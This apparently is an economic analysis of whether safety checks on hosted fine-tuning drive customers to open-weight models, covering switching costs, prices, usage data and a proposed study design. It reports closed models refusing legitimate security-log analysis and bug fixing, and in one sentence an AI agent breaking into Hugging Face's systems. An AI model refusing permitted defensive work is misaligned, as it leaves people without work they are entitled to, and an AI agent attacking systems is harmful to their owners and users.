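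The gap matters more to customers with long or varied work. In Mozilla's comparison, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. The difference is larger for very long documents. On a task that required finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm that searches whole case files in one request would have good reason to stay with a closed model.

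Lambert believes closed models will keep an advantage even if benchmark scores level off. In early 2026 he argued in Interconnects that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI sell an integrated system made up of the model's weights, tools, the hardware and software that serve the model, and a harness, the program that lets it work through a task step by step. One company can adjust all of these to fit each other. An open model has to work in many setups, and several companies have to cooperate to serve it.

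According to Lambert, companies with closed models can keep improving their systems in whatever way customers value. If greater intelligence stopped being useful, they could make the models faster or more energy-efficient. He thinks people who do complex work with coding agents will keep paying for the best system, because even a small improvement raises their output. He compares this to buying an iPhone to avoid the many small annoyances of a cheaper Android phone.

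Lambert's argument is somewhat more credible because he develops open models and has no obvious motive to favour closed ones. Some published scores also reflect the advantage he describes. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so their lead may come partly from the system around the model. But the argument is largely a forecast. Other companies can build harnesses for open models, and Lambert expects new products such as background agents to support both open and closed models.

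Lambert's argument also applies less to customers who tune models. The helpline firm only needs its model to label messages, so it has little use for an elaborate harness. The customers he has in mind have a strong reason to stay with closed models, but they mostly use the best one without tuning it, so strict checks on tuning wouldn't drive them away.

Lambert also predicts that the closed companies will delay releasing their best models to developers, partly to stop competitors from training on the models' outputs. If he is right, customers who want to tune a closed model may have to wait even longer for a good one.

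Customers who tune models are most likely to stay with closed ones if their work suits Gemini 3.8 Flash, or if they have access to GPT-5 tuning and could otherwise run only a small open model. Most developers don't seem to see capability as the main problem with open models. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 17% of 1,411 developers cited inadequate model performance, fewer than cited computing costs (27%) or security, privacy and compliance (26%).

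## What it costs to switch

Switching brings the computing costs and compliance problems that developers named in Mozilla's survey. A customer who replaces a tuned closed model with a tuned open one has to move its data, retrain, test the result and find somewhere to run it. The customer may also need new staff and contracts, and can no longer use much of what it learned about the old model.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists four switching costs for users of American AI labs: accumulated chat history, the set-up of specialised tools such as coding agents, technical configuration such as credentials and access policies, and links to other software. Those links include prompt libraries and internal tests built around one model's behaviour.

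Taboga's list covers users in general, and only part of it applies to customers who tune. The helpline firm uses its model to label messages, so it has no chat history to lose and no coding agent to set up again. Its costs come mostly from prompts and tests, and from the hardware, staff and contracts that Taboga discusses elsewhere in the paper.

### Data, retraining and testing

The training file is the easiest thing to move, because the customer already has it. A short script can usually convert it to the format another service uses. The tuned weights stay with the closed provider, so the customer has to repeat the training on an open model.

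Repeating the fine-tuning costs very little. The managed service Tinker charges $0.44 per million tokens (short pieces of text) to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, up from $0.40 before 17 July (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). If the helpline firm trained three times on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it would pay for 9 million tokens, or about $4.

Together AI, another managed service, charges more for larger models and for methods that adjust every weight. The Together AI prices in the table come from Costbench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*, checked in May 2026, and the OpenAI price comes from Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing*.

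| Service and method | Price per million tokens | Cost of 9 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker, Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $4 |
| Together AI, LoRA, up to 16 billion parameters | $0.48 | $4 |
| Together AI, all weights, up to 16 billion parameters | $1.20 | $11 |
| Together AI, training on preferred and rejected answers, 70 to 100 billion parameters | $3.20 | $29 |
| OpenAI | $25.00 | $225 |

These prices are approximate. Costbench's comparison with OpenAI lists $0.54 for training all the weights, less than half the figure on its other page, and a top price of $8 at Together AI. In Together AI's example of a much larger job, a customer trains a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for 1,000 steps and runs ten checks on a validation file. Even that job, which uses 75.5 million tokens, would cost only about $36 at the LoRA price.

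Testing costs more, because people have to do it. The helpline firm must measure how many threats the new model misses, reset the score that triggers an alert to a human, and check whether prompts written for GPT-4.1 still work. If its tests were designed to catch mistakes that GPT-4.1 tends to make, the firm may have to write new tests.

The firm would have to do some of this work even if it stayed. OpenAI's tuning customers must rebuild on another model once OpenAI retires their tuned models in January 2027. The cost of switching to an open model is therefore only what they would spend beyond the cost of moving to another closed one. This makes it easier for them to leave OpenAI than it was a year earlier.

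### Running the tuned model

Hosting can cost far more than training. Together AI bills separately, by the minute, for a dedicated endpoint, which is hardware reserved for one customer's model (*Pricing*). Wyse, a site that tracks software prices, listed one H100 graphics processor at $3.99 an hour in April 2026. Running it all year at that rate would cost about $35,000. Costbench estimates hosting at $4,700 a month, or $56,400 a year.

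OpenAI charges for a tuned model by the token, at a 50% premium over the untuned one, according to Costbench. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens in 2025, so a tuned version would cost about $3. If the helpline firm handles 5,000 messages a day, at 300 tokens each including instructions, it uses about 550 million tokens a year and pays OpenAI roughly $1,600. The cheaper dedicated host would cost over $33,000 more a year. The two bills would match at about 107,000 messages a day.

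A small customer can avoid most of this bill by running the model only when needed or on hardware it already owns. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, describes the second option. Together AI trains the model and returns the LoRA additions as a small file called an adapter, which the researcher copies to a local cluster and loads into vLLM or Ollama, two programs that run open models. This saves the hosting fee, but someone has to maintain the cluster.

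The usual claim that open models are several times cheaper is based on untuned models that a host shares among many customers, so that nobody pays for idle hardware. A customer that reserves a processor for its own tuned model gets that saving only if it keeps the processor busy.

### Staff and contracts

According to Taboga, turning open weights into a working service requires accelerators (the processors that run AI models), machine-learning staff, a system for evaluating the model, and monitoring. He concludes that only a small but important subset of firms that buy AI services can do this.

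Managed tuning expands that subset, and a service can offer models that few customers could train themselves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker, had added Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters. Huynh, writing for a cloud vendor with an interest in the comparison, estimates that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as the computing power alone. On the helpline firm's $4 job, that premium is two or three dollars, far less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time.

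Managed services have almost eliminated the cost of training, and they can reduce the cost of hosting for a firm that would otherwise buy hardware. They help much less with testing, because only the customer can judge whether the new model misses too many threats.

Contracts can delay a switch even after the engineering work is done. Taboga notes that banks, healthcare providers, law firms and public bodies require documented data handling, audits, control over where data is stored, and a supplier they can hold liable. Downloading a model's weights doesn't give a customer a signed contract with a supplier. A managed service can sign one, but the customer's lawyers still have to review it, and its promises may be weaker than those of a large closed provider. A helpline that handles messages from people in crisis would have to take these contract terms seriously.

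Some organisations are reluctant to switch because of mistaken beliefs about open models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that some believed an open model would expose their private data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept queries to a Chinese model running on the organisation's own machines. A firm that runs the model itself doesn't send its data to any outside company. Until corrected, such beliefs can keep a customer with a closed provider as effectively as a real cost.

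### Experience that does not carry over

Engineers who work with one family of models learn which instructions it follows reliably and what kinds of examples improve it. Some of that knowledge is useless with another family. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this ties a customer to a developer.

Their economic model has two periods. In period 1, a firm called the deployer builds an application on the only AI model available, which belongs to the incumbent developer. In period 2, an entrant offers a rival AI model, and the deployer chooses the more profitable one. The deployer also chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the AI model. Each unit of effort brings in revenue θ, less a licence fee w, and adaptation costs cQ²/A, where c sets the general level of costs and A is higher for an AI model that is easier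 to adapt.

Profit is therefore (θ − w)Q − cQ²/A. It reaches its maximum at Q = A(θ − w)/2c, where it equals A(θ − w)²/4c. If both developers charge the same fee, the deployer picks the model with the higher A. In period 2 the values are:

- Incumbent: A = (1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)
- Entrant: A = (1 + η₁)(1 + ηₑ)

Q₁ is the deployer's effort in period 1, and k measures how much that effort lowers the cost of adapting the same model family again. The η terms measure openness, which includes documentation and tools as well as access to weights. The incumbent's openness in period 1, η₁, helps the entrant because the deployer can reuse published tools and methods with the new model. If both models are equally open in period 2, η₂ and ηₑ cancel, and the deployer stays with the incumbent when kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

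One of Xu and colleagues' illustrations uses θ = 5, c = 1 and a first-period fee of 2.5. If η₁ is 0.3, period 1 effort is 1.3 × 2.5 / 2 = 1.625. The deployer then stays if k = 0.2, which makes the experience term 0.325, but leaves if k = 0.15, which makes it 0.244.

Xu and colleagues don't consider provider checks, but we can add them by multiplying the cost of adapting the incumbent's model by 1 + b. The deployer then stays when (1 + kQ₁)/(1 + b) ≥ 1 + η₁. For a closed incumbent that published nothing reusable, η₁ is 0 and Q₁ falls to 1.25, so with k = 0.2 the checks could raise adaptation costs by 25% before the deployer left. That margin shrinks if the rival is easier to adapt, as an open-weight model may well be, and disappears if openness alone gives the rival a 25% advantage.

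Xu and colleagues show how experience could keep a customer from switching, but they don't estimate k from data, so their model doesn't measure how strong the effect is. They also assume that the competing models are equally capable, and they use "fine-tuning" broadly, to include prompting and connecting a model to a database. In an extension of the model, the deployer can take part of its experience to the rival, which makes the deployer harder for the incumbent to keep.

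They expect k to matter most for products like code assistants, whose makers fit their tests and software closely to one model family, and less for standardised workflows that could use any model. The helpline firm's classifier is closer to a standardised workflow. The firm's most valuable asset is probably its set of labelled messages, which it can use with any model.

### Evidence from what customers use

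If switching were free, customers should move quickly to cheaper models that are equally good. Nagle and Yue tested this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of open and closed models through one interface. They collected daily usage and prices from May to September 2025 and matched the models to benchmark scores.

Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, open models cost on average 16% as much as closed ones, or about one-sixth. In a separate average for the summer, open models cost $0.23 per million tokens and closed models $1.86, or about one-eighth as much for open models. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

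In one comparison, the open model Qwen 235B outscored GPT-4.1, which customers can fine-tune, on GPQA (0.75 to 0.67) and on a coding test, at less than a tenth of the price. Customers still used GPT-4.1 orders of magnitude more.

Nagle and Yue also ran a regression on July 2025 data to compare models with similar prices and benchmark scores. Open models had 63% to 88% less usage than comparable closed ones, although the gap was not statistically significant in versions that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models. They stress that the regression does not identify a cause.

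Switching costs are one of ten possible explanations Nagle and Yue list for the gap. Others include quality that benchmarks miss, the comfort of a famous brand, and customers not noticing that a better model exists. Their data can't separate these, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to switching costs. Some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model, which suggests inattention more than attachment to closed models.

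OpenRouter customers can change models without connecting to a new supplier, so switching costs are a less likely explanation for part of the gap. Nagle and Yue argue that people who choose such a marketplace are unusually willing to try open models, so the preference for closed models may be stronger elsewhere. OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market, and the data exclude models that firms run on their own machines and models that customers have tuned.

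The estimated saving of about $25 billion a year from better choices leaves out the cost of switching, Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* He expects a move to be expensive in the short run even where it pays off later. His own summary, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), adds that closed providers may offer contractual assurances that open alternatives cannot. Taboga also argues that switching costs matter, but he relies on the same OpenRouter figures, so his paper is not independent confirmation.

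*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also used OpenRouter data, but added records of how firms used models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Across 152 models, open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones after controlling for scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (87% in one version of the calculation). Differences in the abilities that benchmarks measure are therefore unlikely to explain the price gap.

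Their preferred estimate of the price elasticity of demand is −1.11, meaning that a 10% price rise goes with roughly 10% less use. This is a short-run figure for different hosts of the same open model, so it is weak evidence about moves between closed and open models. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the response may not reflect customers' decisions. Still, the response is modest given that the hosts were selling the same model.

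In the Azure records, more than half of firms used only one model in a typical month, although the share using several grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most firms with several models still gave over 90% of their work to one of them. This fits a market with high switching costs, but it would also happen if most firms used AI for only one job. Azure's customers also had a narrow choice, since OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones offered there for most of the period.

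Other results from Demirer and colleagues suggest that switching is easy within a model family. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models barely changed. Xu and colleagues' model would predict this if experience carries over only between AI models in the same family. But customers might equally have preferred Claude for reasons unrelated to experience.

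Switching costs are not prohibitive for customers who send requests to a ready-made model. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, and that closed models from the four leading American labs had only 23% of OpenRouter's tokens by July 2026. None of these studies measured what it costs to move a fine-tuned model.

### When checks make a customer leave

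These costs and savings can be combined into a rule. A customer leaves when

B > S + L − P

where B is the burden of the checks, S the one-off cost of switching, L the value lost by using a weaker model, and P the saving from lower prices. All four must cover the same period, such as the year after the move. The right-hand side is the customer's threshold, the burden it will put up with before it leaves.

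A hypothetical customer has S = $60,000 (mostly staff time), L = $20,000 and P = $50,000. Its threshold is 60,000 + 20,000 − 50,000 = $30,000. It stays if the checks cost it $5,000 in delays and extra work, but leaves if they cost it $40,000, and that move counts as displacement.

A second customer with the same S and L but a price saving of $100,000 has a threshold of −$20,000, so it would leave even if the provider had no checks. Someone who knew only that both customers had faced strict checks and then moved to open weights might wrongly blame the checks for the second customer's move as well.

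Checks displace only customers who were already close to switching, those whose threshold for leaving is above zero but below the burden the checks impose. Suppose 1,000 customers have thresholds spread evenly from −$100,000 to $300,000. The 250 with thresholds below zero would leave even without checks. Checks that cost each customer $10,000 would displace another 25, and the remaining 725 would stay. Real thresholds won't be spread so evenly, and if many were just above zero, the same checks would displace many more customers.

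The larger B is, the further a customer can be from switching and still be driven out. B can be very large for a customer the provider refuses outright, because that customer loses the whole advantage of a tuned model over the best closed alternative, such as prompting. If that advantage is worth $200,000 a year, a final refusal would drive out the customer with the $30,000 threshold and many others who had not been thinking of leaving. Ayala's violence classifier may be an example.

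A customer deciding whether to submit its data has to weigh the chance of refusal. Suppose the checks cost $5,000 in work and carry a 10% risk of losing the $200,000 advantage. The expected cost is 5,000 + 0.1 × 200,000 = $25,000, so the customer with the $30,000 threshold submits its file. At a 20% risk, the expected cost is $45,000, and the same customer leaves without submitting its file. A provider that cut false blocks from 20% to 10% would keep this customer without loosening its checks on dangerous data.

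The threshold also depends on how many years the customer plans for, because it pays S once but gains or loses P and L every year. For the customer in the first example, the threshold over n years is 60,000 + 20,000n − 50,000n, or 60,000 − 30,000n, which reaches zero at two years. A firm that plans that far ahead would be indifferent between hosted and open-weight models even without checks, so any added burden could lead it to choose open weights.

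L and P can also be negative. The leading open models now score higher than nearly every closed model that customers can tune, so some customers would gain ability by moving, which makes L negative and lowers their threshold. The helpline firm would pay $33,000 more if it reserved a processor all year, which makes P negative. With P = −$33,000, S = $20,000 and L = 0, its threshold would be $53,000. If it could run the model on hardware it already owned, P would be close to zero and the threshold would drop to about $20,000.

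New customers are easier to displace than established ones. A firm that has never tuned a closed model has no old system to replace or experience to lose, so its S is only the extra work of setting up an open model instead of a closed one. That extra work may be close to zero if the firm has capable engineers and uses a managed service.

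## Whether customers have moved, and why

Customers moved a lot of work to open models during 2026 and most often cite cost as the reason. But few of the published figures cover fine-tuning, and none measure how many customers moved because of provider checks.

### The shift in use

Taboga tracks weekly traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Nagle and Yue studied. He separates the closed models of four American labs (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) from all other models. The table gives his figures in trillions of tokens a week, with the traffic for all other models calculated by subtraction.

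| Week beginning | All models | Four labs' closed models | All other models | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four labs' share hardly changed in 2025, then fell by 39 percentage points in six months. The labs may have lost customers, but their closed models handled almost three times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January, because total traffic grew nearly eightfold. The column for other models overstates the use of open models, since it includes closed models from smaller companies. The last week of data began four days after the release of Kimi K3, when many people were probably trying it out.

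Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many AI models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The Hungarian news site Infostart gives the same figures in its summary of a Financial Times article, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) mentions a record of 62% on 22 August. All three rely on Vercel's data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

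Open models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) puts them at under 4% of spending in June. In July they had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The July figures are probably too low because they cover only four open-weight labs (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leave out Qwen.

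Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense platform Ramp, sounds much less impressed, partly because he looks at spending rather than tokens. He told IT Brew that business spending on open models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, too slowly to threaten the leading labs. Vercel's customers paid about a seventh as much per token for open models as for frontier ones, so a firm could move half its tokens to open models and spend only a small part of its budget on them. Ramp's data may also miss firms that run a downloaded model themselves, because those firms pay for hardware and not for the model.

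The shift was also concentrated in a minority of firms, at least at first. Constellation Research reports that in June about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open model in production. Scott Likens, an AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told IT Brew that clients constantly ask about open models but that he doesn't yet see them used at scale.

Closed models also processed more tokens on Vercel's gateway. Total volume grew 59% from June to July, while open models' share rose from 29% to 36%. If June's total is 100 tokens, closed models handled 71 of them in June and about 102 of 159 in July, an increase of over 40%.

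Google was an exception. Its share fell from 24.0% to 10.7% in a month, or from 24 tokens to 17 on the same scale. Vercel reports that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, and that the change was largest in personal assistants. Customers seem to have actually switched, most likely because of price. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gateway's most used model, costs about a sixteenth of the average per token.

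Vercel describes demand for Kimi K3 as "new rather than diverted", but its only evidence is a slight fall in the use of older Kimi models. This rules out a large shift from older Kimi models but not a shift from closed models, and Vercel also writes that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 now do some of the work that closed models used to do.

### Counting fine-tunes instead of requests

None of these figures can show whether people who used to tune closed models now tune open ones. The nearest thing to a count of tuning comes from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. Someone who publishes a modified model there can tag it with the name of the model it came from. Hugging Face calls such models derivatives, and its dataset sorts them by type.

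| Maker of the original models | Adapters | Other fine-tunes | Compressed copies | All derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 74,703 |
| Black Forest Labs | 37,779 | 812 | 211 | 38,823 |
| Meta | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 | 38,818 |

Hugging Face lists about 123,000 adapters and other fine-tunes of Qwen models, or 92% of Qwen's derivatives. Most of the rest are copies that have been compressed to a smaller size but not trained further.

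The total number of derivatives varies by source. Hugging Face's August report raised it to 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Lambert and Brand (2026) use a stricter method in *The ATOM Report*, counting a derivative only if people have downloaded it more than five times and leaving out files that merely repackage a model for home computers. Even so, they believe spam caused a jump in their data for June 2024.

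By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. This shift was among open models, and Qwen gained mostly from Meta and Mistral. The share would rise equally whether a customer left OpenAI's tuning service or Llama for Qwen.

Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's report that people added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. That comes to between 38,000 and 45,000 over the 212 days. The pace stayed within this narrow range even though open models' share of Vercel's tokens more than tripled between April and July, so use can evidently surge without a surge in published fine-tunes.

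OpenAI also stopped accepting new tuning customers in early May. The daily count of published tuned Qwen models did not rise much afterwards, which suggests that few of the people it turned away published one instead. But most businesses have no reason to publish a model they trained on private data. The helpline firm would keep its classifier to itself, and Hugging Face would record at most a download of the original model. Lambert and Brand point out that even a large deployment can count as a single download.

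AT&T is one of the few large companies known to tune open models for its own use. According to Infostart's summary, it runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within a year. Andy Markus, its head of data and AI, says that once the company tunes these models on its own data, they match or beat closed models on the tasks in question.

### The reasons buyers give

Markus gives cost as the reason. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so if the 40% is a share of tokens, open models handle 18 billion of them. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found for summer 2025, running those tokens on open models instead of closed ones would save about $29,000 a day, or $10.7 million a year. AT&T surely pays different prices, but a company with savings near that size would leave closed providers even if they had no checks.

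Other buyers also talk mainly about money. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that frontier models are priced for the hardest problems and that most work isn't hard. Fitz Nowlan, who is responsible for AI at the software company SmartBear, told IT Brew that his team had spent a year and a half exploring what AI could do for its products without worrying much about cost. Now that the team knows which uses are valuable, it is testing whether an open model could handle some of them for less.

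Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told IT Brew that businesses commonly become interested in open models once they have steady traffic and data from their users. A firm in that position also has what it needs to fine-tune. Customers who fine-tune may therefore be unusually likely to leave for lower prices, which makes it easy to mistake a move to save money for one caused by strict checks.

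Control over data comes up most often in regulated industries. Beltagy says finance and healthcare firms want to keep data on their own machines. Infostart quotes Scott Wallace of Digital Realty, a data-centre company that built an internal chat tool on open models and never puts customers' data into closed external models. Provider checks can't have driven such a firm away from hosted tuning, because it would have refused to upload its training data anyway.

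For a less strict firm, data control and provider checks are harder to separate. Such a firm might let a provider store its training file but object to the provider's staff reading flagged examples. It would probably call this a privacy concern, even though the checks caused it.

Some buyers worry about dependence on one supplier. Nowlan fears that a lab could use its position to launch a product that competes with SmartBear's. Rajeev Singh, chief executive of the software company Smartsheet, told IT Brew that most software vendors probably see open models as a hedge against unpredictable token prices. Smartsheet still relies mostly on models from Anthropic and Amazon, because it cares more about getting products out quickly.

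None of these buyers mentioned safety checks, though at least a few should have if checks were a major cause of the overall shift. But most were discussing requests to finished models, which don't go through the checks on fine-tuning, and a company whose data failed a safety test has little reason to tell a journalist. A small group of refused customers could therefore have left for open models without appearing in these reports.

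### Work that closed models refused

Safety limits do appear as a reason to switch when a closed model refuses a particular task. The best-documented case is from Hugging Face, where an AI agent broke into the company's systems in July 2026. Staff wanted to use AI to analyse the logs the attacker left. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code.

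The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own hardware. According to Fortune (2026), they used it to analyse more than 17,000 logs. Hugging Face says this also kept the attacker's data and any stolen passwords inside its own systems. Another company might have given that as its main reason for using an open model.

This is good evidence because Hugging Face tried closed models first and moved only after they refused, so the refusals caused the move. But the staff needed a model to read logs and did no fine-tuning. Few companies could have switched as easily, since Hugging Face's business is hosting open models and it already had the hardware. It also moved only one urgent task, which doesn't show that it gave up closed models for everything else.

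A second case is much weaker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on them. Nobody has independently confirmed the claim. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, repeated it while arguing that American models shouldn't have limits on tasks that Chinese models will do.

Both cases involve computer security, where defenders have to handle the same material as attackers. Ayala's violence classifier had the same problem with fine-tuning. If provider checks displace customers, security firms, content moderators and crisis services are likely to be among the first to leave, because their legitimate data looks harmful to a filter.

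The same shift might be happening on a larger scale with image models. Flux, an open image model from Black Forest Labs, has 38,823 derivatives on Hugging Face, and 97% of them are adapters. People commonly train adapters to reproduce an artist's style or a person's face, and some of the results would break a closed service's rules. However, the dataset doesn't record what each adapter depicts or whether its maker ever tried a closed service.

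### What OpenAI's closure can and cannot show

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, which is stricter than any check on customers' data. It stopped new customers from training on 7 May 2026 and inactive ones on 2 July, and it will stop everyone else on 6 January 2027. The July cut-off was lenient, because an organisation could keep training if it had sent even one request to a tuned model since about 3 May.

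OpenAI's notice gives the dates but no reason. The customer who started the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspects that OpenAI wants to save money. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer suggests a shortage of computing power, and another asks whether newer models will follow instructions well enough to make tuning unnecessary. Nobody in either thread attributes the decision to safety or names the service they plan to use next.

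A count of where these customers went would set an upper limit on how many customers stricter checks would push to open-weight models. A customer who would leave OpenAI for open-weight tuning under stricter checks must prefer open-weight tuning to every other alternative, including prompting a newer model or tuning one at Google. Closing OpenAI's service removes only an option that customer would already have rejected, so everyone whom stricter checks would displace should also move to open-weight tuning when the service closes.

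If 200 of every 1,000 customers turned to open-weight tuning after the closure, stricter checks at OpenAI could have pushed at most 200 to do so. The true number would be lower, because many of the 200 would have passed the checks and stayed, and some would have left anyway to save money. The limit of 200 assumes that prices and models stay the same and that other closed providers don't tighten their checks at the same time.

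Neither OpenAI nor anyone else has published a count of the customers who have moved, and nobody could use one to work out how many the checks alone would have displaced. The closure of fine-tuning applies to customers with harmless data as well as those with dangerous data, so there are no accepted customers to compare with the refused ones. It also coincided with the releases of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which gave customers a reason to try open models even if they still had access to tuning. The customers who keep access until January are those who used their tuned models most recently, so they may differ from those who lost it earlier.

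Vercel's data give limited evidence of what customers do when they lose a closed model. Export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks, until 1 July 2026. Its daily volume on Vercel's gateway then returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but Vercel reports that nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had never used it before. Unless the number of teams grew about tenfold while the volume stayed the same, many earlier users didn't come back.

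Vercel doesn't report where those users went, so they may have moved to another closed model. They can also switch by changing only one line of code, while a customer with a tuned model has to train and test a new one. Still, the episode suggests that customers can stay away from a model long after a short interruption ends. A provider that wrongly refuses a customer for a month might not win that customer back by correcting the mistake.

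### Displacement in crime prevention

Criminologists have for decades studied a similar objection, that better locks or cameras in one neighbourhood will send burglars to the next. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 observations in which a researcher could check whether crime had shifted to another place, time, target, method, type of offence or offender.

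Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite: crime also fell somewhere the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the crime prevented in the target area with the crime that moved nearby. When crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measure still reduced crime overall.

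The 26% is the share of observations in which researchers found any displacement, and one evaluation could supply several observations. It is not the share of crimes that moved, and it would be wrong to use it as the chance that a refused customer tunes an open model. The review does show that blocked activity often does not reappear elsewhere, even when people have an obvious alternative.

There are good reasons to expect customers who face strict checks on hosted fine-tuning to move elsewhere more often than burglars do. A company that switches to an open model already has its training file and usually breaks no law, whereas a burglar who tries a new neighbourhood has to learn its streets and risks arrest again. Most companies also have a legitimate job to finish, while some burglars act only because they see an easy opportunity.

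Displaced tuning would also be harder to detect than displaced burglary. Researchers can compare burglary reports from the neighbourhoods around a target area, but nobody receives reports of what companies train on their own hardware. A study could therefore find little displacement because its data left out the tuning that had moved.

Checks on hosted fine-tuning could plausibly have a diffusion of benefits, making even open models safer. A company that is told its file was refused for containing bad advice might remove that advice before training any model, open or closed. This is only a possibility, and it depends on the provider telling customers what was wrong, which OpenAI and Microsoft do only in part.

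### A study that could settle the question

Comparing refused customers with accepted ones would be misleading, because the two groups have different data and often do different work. A better study would compare customers who narrowly failed a provider's test with customers who narrowly passed it. This is a regression discontinuity design, which researchers use when a rule treats people on either side of a cut-off differently.

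OpenAI's test would suit it well. For each category i, let fᵢ be the tuned model's failure rate and tᵢ the highest rate that OpenAI allows. The distance from refusal is then

m = max(fᵢ − tᵢ)

where the maximum is over all 13 categories. OpenAI blocks the model if m is above zero. The researchers would record m for each customer's first attempt, then find out whether the customer tuned an open model for the same job in the next six months. A model with m slightly above zero is much like one with m slightly below it, and the random variation between test runs makes it partly a matter of luck which side a model falls on. If more of the refused customers tune open models, the difference is probably due to the refusal.

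Suppose 12% of customers just below the limit tune an open model within six months, and 20% of those just above it do. The refusal then raised the share by eight percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.08² ≈ 325

customers on each side. The real number would be higher, because researchers also have to allow for a gradual change in behaviour as m rises. Only a large provider would have that many borderline cases.

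The study has to group customers by their first attempt because they can change their data and try again. If it used final results, the refused group would contain only customers who couldn't or wouldn't fix their files. Some customers who are refused at first will pass later. If 40% never do, and if a temporary refusal drives nobody away, a permanent refusal raises the share that moves by 8 / 0.4 = 20 points. The second assumption is doubtful because some customers may leave after a single failure, so the eight-point effect of a first refusal is safer to report.

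Finding out where customers went would be the hardest part. Microsoft is in the best position to do it, because it sells tuning of both OpenAI's models and open ones. It could see whether a customer it refused for GPT-4.1 tuned Llama or Qwen on its platform a week later. The researchers would need other managed services to cooperate to detect moves to them, and could learn about self-run tuning only by asking customers. Some customers might not answer honestly, especially if their data broke the provider's rules.

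OpenAI may already have records for a simpler version of the study. On 2 July it cut off organisations that had not used a tuned model for 60 days, but let those with more recent use keep access. Tracking organisations just either side of the 60-day cutoff would show how losing access affects occasional users, though some may have sent a request just to stay eligible.

Comparing customers just above and below a refusal threshold would miss those who leave before submitting a file. To include them, a provider could announce stricter checks to a randomly chosen half of its customers a few months before the rest. If 60% of customers under the old rules submitted a file in those months, but only 54% of those under the new rules did, the announcement would have deterred six in every hundred customers. A survey of both groups could then estimate how many of those six tuned an open model instead,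 and how many switched to prompting or gave up.

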